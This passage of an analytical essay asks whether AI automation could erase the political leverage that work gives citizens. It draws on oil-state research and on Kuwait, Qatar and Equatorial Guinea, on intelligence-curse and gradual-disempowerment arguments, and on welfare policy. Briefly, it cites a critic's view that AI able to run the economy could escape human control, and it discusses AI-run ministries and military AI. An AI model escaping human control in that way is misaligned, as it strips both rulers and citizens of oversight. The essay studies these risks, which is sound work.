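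But these people were always a minority, and most other voters expected to grow old or feared losing their jobs. Their experience shows that a democracy can protect people who do not work when most others do. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a country where hardly anyone works.

### What depended on being needed

Valuable labor does not by itself bring political power. In 1860, about four million enslaved people in the American South produced the country's most valuable export and had no political rights. Their owners used violence to force them to work. Workers gained leverage when they were both needed by employers and free to stop working.

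The leverage of workers and soldiers probably did more to secure higher wages, social insurance and taxes on the rich than to secure the vote. Elites extended the vote for many reasons, including fear of people who had just lost their work. But strikes and mass armies gave rulers a reason to keep making concessions between elections. Taxpayers had some of the same leverage, at least in countries whose governments depended on taxes.

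Labor's value may also have helped protect the vote after people had won it. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. About 12 million German workers went on strike, the capital lost its gas, water and electricity, and senior officials refused to cooperate. The coup collapsed within days. In July 1932, the national government under Franz von Papen removed the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. Union leaders considered another general strike and decided against it. Their reasons included the risk of civil war, the split between Social Democrats and Communists, and the roughly six million unemployed, many of whom might have taken the strikers' jobs.

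## How do governments treat citizens whose work and taxes they do not need?

Taxpayers have leverage over a government that needs their money, just as strikers have leverage over an employer that needs their work. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, until a war against the Scots left him short of money. He called Parliament back in 1640, and within about a year its members had made him agree to regular parliaments and give up taxes they had not approved. If he had had enough income from another source, such as oil, he might never have called them.

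Some governments can pay officials and soldiers by selling oil abroad, and they need only a small workforce to pump it. These are the closest existing examples of countries whose income hardly depends on most citizens' work. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and secure government jobs, while Equatorial Guinea has left most of its people poor. In all three, citizens have little say in government.

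### The rentier state

Economists call income beyond the cost of producing something "rent". If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rent and little from taxing its people.

Political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits Hussein Mahdavy with the modern meaning of "rentier state". Writing about Iran in 1970, Mahdavy stressed that such a state's income comes from foreigners. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the state itself receives the money and that only a few people do the work that earns it, while everyone else just helps to distribute or spend it. The condition about work separates oil from crops such as cotton and coffee, which need many workers.

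According to the theory, a government with enough rent can leave people untaxed, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies and pay for a larger army and police force. Ross adds an explanation based on work. In most countries that grew rich, people moved into factories and offices, where they gained skills that employers needed and got better at organizing, but oil can make a country rich without that change.

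### A comparison of 113 countries

Ross tested the theory with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then estimated how strongly oil reliance predicted the score five years later, allowing for the country's earlier score, its income per person, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

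A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points. Oil did the most harm in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field worth $10 billion a year lowered the predicted score by 0.93 points if income had been $800 a person, and by 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory, since farming yields less rent and employs more people.

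The bargain over taxes explains only part of this. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue that came from ordinary taxes on people and firms, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Government spending accounted for about 7% of the effect and military spending for 6%. These measures are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. Higher taxes went with more democracy, but the link disappeared after two or three years. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand representation. His view fits more recent events in Saudi Arabia, which introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018, tripled it in 2020, and still has no elected national legislature.

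A larger problem is that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Sheikhs and kings ruled most of the Arabian Peninsula long before anyone drilled there. One remedy is a method called fixed effects, which compares each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used this method. Only income and the country's earlier score did, so the test may have been too demanding for 27 years of data.

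### Did oil change the countries that found it?

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo collected a much longer record, going back to 1800, for *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They checked whether 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals became less democratic as their resource income grew. Only eight did, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no harm to democracy from oil in statistical tests on up to 163 countries, which also compared each country with its own past.

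Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Haber and Menaldo's country histories had no control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, which suggests that oil held democracy back.

Andersen and Ross also argued that most of the 200 years provided little useful evidence. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies controlled most of the trade and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

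Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's model, oil's effect on democracy turned negative, even when they compared each country with its own past.

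Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, though the effect they find is modest. In one version of their calculation, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If the effect begins in 1984 instead of 1980, the drop is 4.7 points. They think both estimates are too low, because the estimates average over all countries and oil seems to matter only in dictatorships. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalization was the cause. Oil prices soared in the same decade, and many of the countries that became democracies after 1980 did so for other reasons, such as the collapse of Soviet power in Eastern Europe. Their model accounts for the regional spread of democracy, which removes some of this problem but probably not all.

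In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross reported that since 1980 oil producers in the developing world had become about 50% more likely to have autocratic rulers than their neighbors without oil.

### Institutions that came first

Oil seems to help dictators stay in power more than it helps anyone overthrow a democracy. Several studies that Andersen and Ross cite found that oil income made dictatorships less likely to become democracies and had no average effect on existing democracies. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, found oil in 1969, and is still a democracy. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held competitive elections throughout, although it ranked first in Ross's list of countries by reliance on non-fuel minerals.

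Institutions also affect whether resources make a country richer. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, separate "producer friendly" institutions, where people earn more by running a business, from "grabber friendly" ones, where they earn more by getting hold of the resource money. They find that resources raise income in the first case and lower it in the second. However, most of their institutional ratings date from the 1980s, when many of the countries had exported resources for decades, so resource money may already have shaped the institutions. Their study is also about income, not political rights, and a country can have honest courts and growing incomes without letting anyone vote.

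The political scientist Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich resist sharing the vote because poor voters would tax them. If oil money pays for schools and pensions, the rich have less reason to fear those taxes. Dunning's main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for four decades after 1958 while oil paid for much of the state.

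### Life in Kuwait, Qatar and Equatorial Guinea

The table gives rounded figures from the World Bank, the United Nations and Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 100.

| | Kuwait | Qatar | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 4.5 million | About 3 million | 1.9 million |
| Citizens | 1.5 million | Under 400,000 | Most residents |
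| Output per resident | $32,000 | $76,000 | $7,000 |
| Life expectancy | Over 80 | Over 80 | About 64 |
| Freedom score, 2025 report | 31 | 25 | 5 |

Kuwaitis pay no income tax. The state gives them free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and interest-free housing loans, and it employs around four-fifths of working citizens. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), and do most of the work in private firms and homes. Qatar has a similar system and even fewer citizens to share the income.

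This generosity is possible because few citizens share the revenue. Kuwait and Nigeria looked almost equally reliant on oil in Ross's data, at 46% and 45% of GDP. But the same $50 billion of annual oil revenue would come to about $33,000 for each of 1.5 million Kuwaitis and about $220 for each of some 230 million Nigerians, so no Nigerian government could support its people on oil alone.

Governments with few citizens are not always generous, though. Equatorial Guinea has only slightly more people than Kuwait has citizens. After companies found large offshore fields in the mid-1990s, its output per person grew around tenfold within a decade, yet about three-quarters of the population still counted as poor in a 2006 household survey. Human Rights Watch, in *Manna from Heaven?* (2017), found that in the years with available figures, the government had spent only 2 to 3 percent of its budget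 on health and education, and around 80 percent on large construction projects. About 7 in every 100 children in Equatorial Guinea die before the age of five, compared with about 4 in Ghana, where output per person is roughly a third as high.

President Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since he overthrew his uncle in 1979, and official results gave him about 95% of the vote in 2022. His dictatorship began well before the country produced oil, but oil gave the ruling family a great deal to steal, and they did not need a healthy or educated population to get it. A French court convicted his son, the country's vice president, of embezzling public money and confiscated his mansion in Paris.

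Kuwait's rulers had more reason to look after their citizens. Before oil, they relied on merchants for customs duties and loans, and in 1938 the merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. Jill Crystal, whom Ross cites, found that oil later made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. But Kuwait's rulers still needed their citizens' loyalty. When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed the whole country, and in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) the political scientist Michael Herb traces Kuwait's elected parliament partly to that threat. The emir dissolved parliament in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family promised leading Kuwaitis that it would restore parliament, and elections followed in 1992.

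So Kuwaitis had some leverage even though the government did not depend on their taxes or, for the most part, their labor. Their leverage was strongest when the ruling family's survival was in doubt.

### Being provided for and having a say

In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) to every citizen, along with more than a year of free basic food. Officially, the gift marked several national anniversaries. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, he was paying people in a dangerous year without giving up any power. Governments with oil revenue can afford such payments for longer.

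Citizens who have benefits but no political power have to trust the ruler to keep providing those benefits. Kuwait's parliament could once question ministers and block laws, according to Libnanews' *Kuwait mass withdrawals of nationality*. In May 2024, Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved it and suspended several articles of the constitution for up to four years. In September 2026, Kuwait's highest court sentenced several former members of parliament to prison on charges such as spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). Many of the charges concerned social media posts, including criticism of compulsory fingerprint and face scans.

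Kuwait's government has also been revoking citizenship, and by February 2026 it had done so for at least 50,000 people, according to Semafor's *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* (2026). The interior minister said a new law was needed partly to stop abuse of the welfare benefits that come with citizenship. Most of those affected are women, many of whom became citizens through marriage. The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'* describes a grandmother originally from Jordan, a citizen for more than 20 years, who learned she had lost her citizenship when her payment for an exercise class failed because her bank account was temporarily frozen. In August 2026 the government barred the remaining naturalized citizens from voting, according to Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026).

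Money is unlikely to be the main motive for Kuwait's campaign to strip people of citizenship, since the 50,000 people affected are only about 3% of Kuwaiti citizens. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate* attributes the campaign to nativism, which it says became official policy under the present emir. Still, fewer citizens means more oil income for each, so those who keep their citizenship have less reason to object.

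Qataris gave up some political power with much less conflict. In 2021 they elected 30 of the 45 members of a council that advises the emir and approves laws. Citizens kept their benefits after a 2024 constitutional change, approved by over 90% of voters according to official results, let the emir appoint all the members again.

Foreign workers in the Gulf are in the opposite position. Employers cannot do without them, but most have no prospect of citizenship, and the state can deport them. When Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait went on strike over pay in 2008, the government set a minimum wage for cleaners but also deported hundreds of the strikers. Workers have far less leverage than the British miners had if employers can replace them from abroad, even if the country could not function without them.

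### How automation would differ from oil

Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, but the two are only partly alike. Oil states need less tax from their citizens, but they still need people to build, clean, nurse and serve in the police, many of whom they hire from abroad. A government with AI and robots that could do all this work would need no human labor for it, and fewer people could stop its rulers by refusing to cooperate.

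Automation might be gentler than oil in other ways. Governments own most of the world's oil, while private firms own most AI systems. A government that wanted income from AI would have to tax those firms, so it would still depend on taxpayers, though perhaps only a few very rich owners. Those owners could bargain for themselves, as Kuwait's merchants did before oil, without winning anything for the rest of the population.

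Automation would also reach long-established democracies, where oil has done the least damage. But only a few of these countries, such as Norway, have had a large oil income per person, and even Norway taxes its people heavily and relies on their work. There has not yet been a long-established democracy in which most citizens paid little tax and did little work that anyone needed.

Oil income falls when prices drop or fields run dry, and governments then need their citizens' work and taxes again. Laurie Brand, cited by Ross, found that pressure for representation grew in Jordan when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad declined in the 1980s. Riots over price rises broke out in April 1989, and King Hussein held the first general election in 22 years that November. AI systems would not run dry like an oilfield, so a government funded by their output might never run short of money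 as Jordan's did.

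## Could AI end the political leverage that labor gives?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect AI to put most governments and large companies in much the same position as an oil state. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or revolting. A government that lives on income tax gains from building schools, because educated people earn more. Tech companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rival firms wanted to hire the same programmers.

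The argument that AI would end this arrangement has four steps.

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people largely because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. AI and robots will do the work and the fighting for less, and their owners will pay most of the taxes.
3. Governments and companies will then have less reason to serve ordinary people.
4. Without that reason, the rights people already have will not last.

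History supports part of this argument. Strikes and mass armies won people higher pay, social insurance and taxes on the rich. They also helped win people the vote, although that had other causes. The claim that AI will replace people in nearly all work is a forecast. The claim that rulers would then care less about people is an inference, and oil states provide the closest test of it. The claim that existing rights would not last is mostly argument, and critics have attacked it more than the rest.

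### How the versions differ

Drago and Laine describe an "intelligence curse," in which rulers and owners stay in control but stop investing in everyone else. Parents might still want a human teacher, they say, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have little reason to pay for schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If corporate taxes reached similar shares, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

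*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. In this scenario, companies and ministries replace people with AI one decision at a time because their competitors are doing the same. Each replacement removes somebody whose needs the organization had to consider and who might have objected to what it was doing. Eventually, even the rich and the officials nominally in charge might be unable to control the outcome.

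*AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a loop in which inequality weakens democracy and weaker democracy increases inequality. This argument needs much weaker assumptions, because the loop could start when AI makes incomes more unequal, long before it can do every job. Bell and Korinek expect inequality to give the rich more influence and to bring corruption, populism and public discontent. A sudden shock, such as mass layoffs, could speed up the loop, and a country might then settle into a state with very unequal incomes and little political voice for most people.

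Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that democracies accept people's claims on public money partly because those people seem to contribute. They fear that a democracy in which most citizens looked like claimants "might not survive for long as a democracy." They are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030 but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They also think a crisis could come well before AI can do everything, if labor's share of income fell steeply.

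Their evidence is how American lawmakers treat working-age adults without jobs. In July 2025, for example, Congress passed a law that will require many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. This fits their account of a country where most voters have jobs. If most voters had lost their jobs, they could elect lawmakers who would repeal such a rule, as long as elections still decided who governed.

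### Would owners still need customers?

People often argue that companies need customers, so owners would never let everyone else become poor. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models when this would be true. People in the model buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. A company that mass-produces a good needs the same team of skilled staff however much it sells, so it needs many customers. AI can replace these staff.

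Suppose there are 100 people and 20 goods, each made by one company and sold for $1. Sixty unskilled people earn $10 each and buy goods 1 to 10. Forty skilled people earn $20 each and buy all twenty. Each sale brings the company 60 cents after production costs, and each company pays $20 in extra salaries for skill. The maker of good 1 sells to everybody and makes a profit of $40. The maker of good 20 sells only to the forty skilled people and makes a profit of $4.

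Once AI replaces the skilled staff, nobody pays extra for skill and everyone earns $10. The makers of goods 1 to 10 keep all their customers and save $20 each, while the makers of goods 11 to 20 lose all their customers. The government could restore some of those lost sales by taxing profits and sharing the money equally among the 100 people. The table shows each owner's profit after tax.

| Policy | Makers of goods 1–10, each | Maker of good 12 | Maker of good 20 | All owners together |
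|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government blocks AI | $40 | $4 | $4 | $440 |
| AI, no tax | $60 | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| AI, 28% tax, $2 for everyone | $43 | $43 | $0 | $520 |
| AI, 83% tax, $10 for everyone | $10 | $10 | $10 | $200 |

If the maker of good 12 could set policy alone, it would choose AI and a 28% tax. The maker of good 20 would choose the 83% tax, because its profit would be $10 instead of $4. But if the government could not collect more than half of profits, people would never be rich enough to buy good 20, and its maker would want AI blocked. So some owners have a selfish reason to support a basic income.

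The result changes if the owners who pay politicians the most decide policy. Owners as a group make the most money with AI and no tax, so the makers of necessities can outbid everyone else, and Saint-Paul finds that redistribution falls to zero. If owners expected popular pressure to force a tax above about 48% in this example, they would pay to keep AI blocked instead. Saint-Paul adds that owners who value staying in business for its own sake would also spend more to block it.

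The blogger cousin_it (2026) argues in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* that owners don't need customers. Lions would gladly eat any food a company gave them, but the company would get nothing in return. People whose work is worth little likewise have little to offer sellers. The table supports this, since every increase in the tax lowers the owners' total profits. The maker of good 12 gains from the 28% tax only because other owners pay most of it.

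Saint-Paul's workers also keep their $10 wage for unskilled work. If machines did that work too, people would have no wage, and owners could use the machines to make what they wanted for themselves. AI companies could also trade with one another, such as energy for chips or land for research. Drago and Laine think that landlords and energy companies would do well in such an economy while café chains and marketing firms disappeared. Nobody has observed an economy like this, but I can find nothing in economic theory that rules it out.

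For now, companies depend on ordinary customers, since household spending makes up about two-thirds of American output. Retailers, carmakers and banks would lose a great deal if most people's pay collapsed, and they would probably lobby for some kind of support. These companies would be powerful allies for ordinary people during the transition, but they would weaken as their sales shrank.

### Would rulers still need people to carry out orders?

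A ruler who can do without workers and taxpayers still needs people to police the streets and run government offices, and those people can refuse. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, while thousands of armed police, soldiers and militia stood ready. Local commanders had no clear orders from Berlin and held their forces back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. During the Kapp coup of 1920, the German central bank refused to give the plotters money.

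Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), studied 323 campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. One reason they give is that soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides when protesters are peaceful and numerous.

Two of the Arab uprisings of 2011 suggest that rulers are more likely to survive protests when their enforcers have fewer ties to the crowd. In Egypt, the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak fell within two weeks. In Bahrain, the police and army included many recruits from Pakistan, Syria and Jordan. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 more troops and police, the government cleared the protest camp, and the royal family still rules. The two countries differ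 in many other ways, however. Soldiers' sympathy is also not a dependable protection, since Egyptian forces killed more than 800 protesters in a single day in 2013.

Autonomous weapons, unlike soldiers, would have no ties to the crowds they were used against. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* lists them, along with surveillance and production without workers, among the changes that would give rulers more power while making them less dependent on the population. Surveillance used to take many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million citizens. AI systems could read every message and track every face with a small fraction of that staff.

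AI could also help dictators govern. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the center, and *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) suggests that AI might remove that weakness. Human officials slow down, leak or refuse orders they think are illegal, but AI systems running a ministry would do so only if someone had built them to.

No army or government works this way yet. Drones still need operators, mechanics and factory workers, who could also refuse to cooperate, although a ruler would have to win over hundreds or thousands of people instead of hundreds of thousands. Cheap drones might also reach citizens and armed groups, which could keep rulers afraid of revolt. Von Knebel mentions this possibility but notes that such widespread weapons would themselves be dangerous. Drago and Laine expect governments to spot nearly every serious threat before it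 grows.

Who controls the AI systems would matter more than how many there are. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small group could gain control gradually as well as through a military coup. As one remedy, Hadshar favors giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that a president's office could not outmatch the courts and the legislature. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, such as orders to fire on peaceful protesters, but a ruler who controlled the training could undo this.

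All of this assumes that someone would control the AI systems. One critic of *The Intelligence Curse* argued on the forum LessWrong that AI able to run the whole economy could probably escape human control, in which case the rulers would lose their power too.

### Would rights outlast the need for labor?

Citizens whose labor nobody needed would still have votes, courts and property. Drago and Laine think competition between countries could erode these protections. They borrow an example from research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. If AI resembles bronze, countries that spend their money on machines might overtake countries that spend it on people.

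How strong this pressure is depends on the cost of supporting people. In the imaginary country whose output rose tenfold, paying all ten workers their old wage would take 6% of the new output, and a smaller share as output grew further. A country at war might feel it could not spare 6%, but a rich country at peace could easily afford it, so competition alone would not force it to abandon its people.

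On Von Knebel's reading of the research, rulers shared power when inequality was falling, when they needed mass armies and when employers needed educated workers. He doubts Acemoglu and Robinson's view that fear of revolt was the main cause. Democracies then lasted, he argues, because they outperformed rival dictatorships. One study he cites found that becoming a democracy raised output per person by about 20%, and democracies have also won most of their wars. Von Knebel thinks automation could weaken each of these advantages. He admits that democracy is too recent to provide many cases, and his claims about AI are projections from those few.

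The end of mass armies is a partial test of what happens when governments need people less. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and no established democracy took the vote away from its former conscripts. But the top American income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, and unions lost members over the same period. Those changes had many causes, and governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers, but the pattern suggests that people who lose leverage lose money and influence sooner than they lose the vote. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, similarly warn of wealth and power becoming so concentrated that only a facade of democracy remains.

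Democracies also fail for reasons unrelated to the value of labor. Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and that only about a fifth of democracies that begin to shift this way avoid a breakdown. Nearly all of the 42 countries still needed their workers.

Wealth seems to protect democracy. In 1996, Adam Przeworski and colleagues reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in the mid-1970s. Thailand has since had a coup at a higher income, but the general pattern holds. If AI makes countries much richer, their democracies might be safer. However, most people in almost every rich democracy have also had valuable labor, so researchers can't tell from the historical record which of the two protected democracy.

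Critics of Kulveit and colleagues base their objections more on property ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of their case unconvincing, because some people would still own capital after wages disappeared and could have AI invest it for them. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper made a similar point about companies, which already serve shareholders who have little idea what the managers are doing. These are good objections to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control of its wealth, but they apply much less to people who own almost nothing, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital.

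David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied to this kind of objection in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. But on Crafts's estimates, landowners' rents roughly doubled between 1770 and 1860, because the economy grew more than fourfold while their share of British income more than halved. Owners of ordinary shares might also grow richer under AI while losing influence.

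### Could AI help citizens, and is there time?

AI could also give ordinary people more political power. A personal AI system could read a thousand-page bill, explain who it would hurt and find others who object to it. Organizing used to depend on factories and unions to bring people together, and AI might partly take over that role.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that loyal AI advisers would help but doubt that they would be enough. One of them, answering critics online, gave the example of several small states in an arms race. Even if each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, they might fail to stop the race because each would fear that the others were cheating. It is unclear, including to Kulveit and colleagues, whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes better advised. Rich people could also afford more capable AI advisers than everyone else. Drago and Laine hope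 that AI will make cooperation easier, but they expect it to replace workers first.

If people lose their leverage over decades, they also have time to use their votes to secure income and legal protection for later. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who noticed the loss might interrupt that progress. But a slow change may offer no obvious moment to act, and support for strong measures would have to build while most people still had jobs. Drago and Laine themselves think strong democracies could escape the curse, and they expect it to be worst under autocracies.

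The politics of AI and jobs is still unsettled. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that many people fear losing their jobs to AI while a majority seem optimistic about its overall effect, and that answers vary with age and survey wording. Forecasts of which jobs are at risk also differ widely, which may be why opinion has not settled. The same paper argues that AI's enormous cost has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in shaping the rules that govern them.

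Lawmakers' first steps have been modest. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. In August 2025, AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 elections. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group that favors regulation. As in Saint-Paul's model, owners were paying to influence policy and disagreed about what they wanted. But their dispute was mainly over how strictly to regulate AI and hardly addressed who would support people without work.

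## What has protected people who do not work?

Governments already support millions of people who have no job. In October 2026, 163.6 million Americans were in work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), out of a population of about 338 million. More than half the country had no job, mostly because they were too young, too old or too ill, or were looking after somebody. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that rich countries therefore don't need new policies for AI, because they can tax people who have income and spend the money on child allowances, health care, education and unemployment benefits. He adds that machines that raise output make this easier to afford.

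Governments could probably afford to support people who lose their work to AI. But they support some people without jobs much better than others, and people displaced by AI may not be among the well supported.

A 2017 article in the magazine Jacobin, which Subjective News Reader (2017) reposted, found that 49% of Americans had no labor income. Of those, 46% were children, 24% were 65 or older, 10% were disabled, 8% cared for relatives and 6% were students. Everyone else, including the unemployed, made up the remaining 6%. AI would mainly add to this last group.

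Finland has a similar balance, with about 2.6 million of its 5.6 million people in work. According to All Things Nordic (2025), it spent 32.5% of GDP on social benefits in 2024, the highest share in the European Union, where the average was 27.3%. Across the EU, old-age and survivors' pensions made up 41.5% of this spending and health care 29.7%. In Denmark, about 6% of people live on less than half the median income, compared with an average of 11.1% across rich countries, according to the OECD's *Social policy*.

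Many people without jobs live on a relative's wage, but some families have no worker. In the United States, 59.4 million people lived in such families in 2025, and 30.8% of them were poor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). Among people in families with at least two full-time, year-round workers, 0.3% were poor. More than two-thirds of the people in families without a worker were not poor, largely because of public pensions.

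### Pensioners

Social Security, the American public pension, pays people who have worked for about ten years an amount that depends on their past earnings. It also covers disabled workers and the families of workers who have died. Workers and their employers pay for it through a tax on wages. In 2025, 185 million people paid in and 70 million received benefits, according to the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*. The payments kept 28.8 million people out of poverty, 21.0 million of them 65 or older.

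| Age | Poverty rate, 1966 | 1974 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| 18 to 64 | 10.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 65 and over | 28.5% | 14.6% | 9.8% |

The Congressional Research Service attributes the steep fall in poverty among older people mainly to increases in Social Security around 1970. Their poverty rate is higher on a newer "supplemental" measure, which also counts taxes, food aid and medical bills. On that measure, 15.4% of older Americans are poor, a larger share than in either of the other age groups.

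Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay into Social Security so that they would feel entitled to their pensions. With those taxes in place, he told an adviser, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." People can feel they have earned a pension even if their taxes did not cover it. Ida May Fuller, the first person to receive a monthly check, paid $24.75 in tax and collected about $22,900 before she died at 100. The legal right to a pension is also not very secure. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled against a man who lost his pension after the government deported him for past membership in the Communist Party, and held that Congress may change the benefits.

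Pensioners' votes protect them better than the courts do. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues that Social Security itself turned older Americans, who had once taken little part in politics, into the most active age group. The program gave them money, free time in retirement and a benefit to defend. Her summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans*, reports that older people with low and middle incomes are more likely than wealthy ones to vote, donate to campaigns and write to their representatives when Social Security is at issue. Older people also became healthier and better educated over the same decades, which would have raised turnout anyway. But richer people usually take more part in politics than poorer ones, so the reversal on this issue is good evidence that the benefit itself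 affects participation.

Politicians have learned to be careful about cutting pensions. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting them for people who retired early, and within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 to condemn the proposal. Two years later Congress raised the full pension age from 65 to 67, but only for people who were then 45 or younger. The 2025 budget law gave people over 65 a temporary extra tax deduction. The same law cut food assistance and health care for people on low incomes by more than any previous law, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What to Watch for in Next Week's Release of Census Data*.

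### Children

Children cannot vote, and American support for them has been much less stable. In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit from $2,000 to $3,000 a child, or $3,600 for the youngest, and for the first time paid it in full to parents who earned little or nothing. Child poverty, by the supplemental poverty measure, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest rate on record, according to the Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). The increase expired after a year. Child poverty was 13.7% in 2023 and 13.4% in 2024, according to Children's HealthWatch's *Statement on 2024 Supplemental Poverty Measure Report*. Statisticians have since corrected errors in the measure, which changed the overall poverty rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points in any year, according to *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates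 from 2019 to 2024* (2026).

In *Child Poverty Remains Unacceptably High, New Federal Changes Unlikely to Move Needle*, Butkus (2025) blames the rebound in child poverty on Congress's failure to renew the larger child tax credit. The end of one-off pandemic checks, which had also lifted incomes in 2021, explains part of it too. Still, Congress let the larger credit expire knowing that it had worked. Congress has since set the credit at $2,200, but about 19 million children get only part of it or nothing because their parents earn too little, according to First Focus' *Child poverty up 158%, uninsured rate rises as well*. A family in which both parents lost their jobs to AI could therefore lose the credit as well as the wages.

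Children in the United States still get a great deal of public help. Without it, 25% of them would have been poor in 2024, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Measuring Access to Opportunity in the United States* (2025). Children in some other countries do better, though they cannot vote either. Finland has paid a monthly benefit for nearly every child since 1948, whatever the parents earn. The benefit has no expiry date, and a government that abolished it would be taking money from most parents in the country.

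### Adults whom others expect to work

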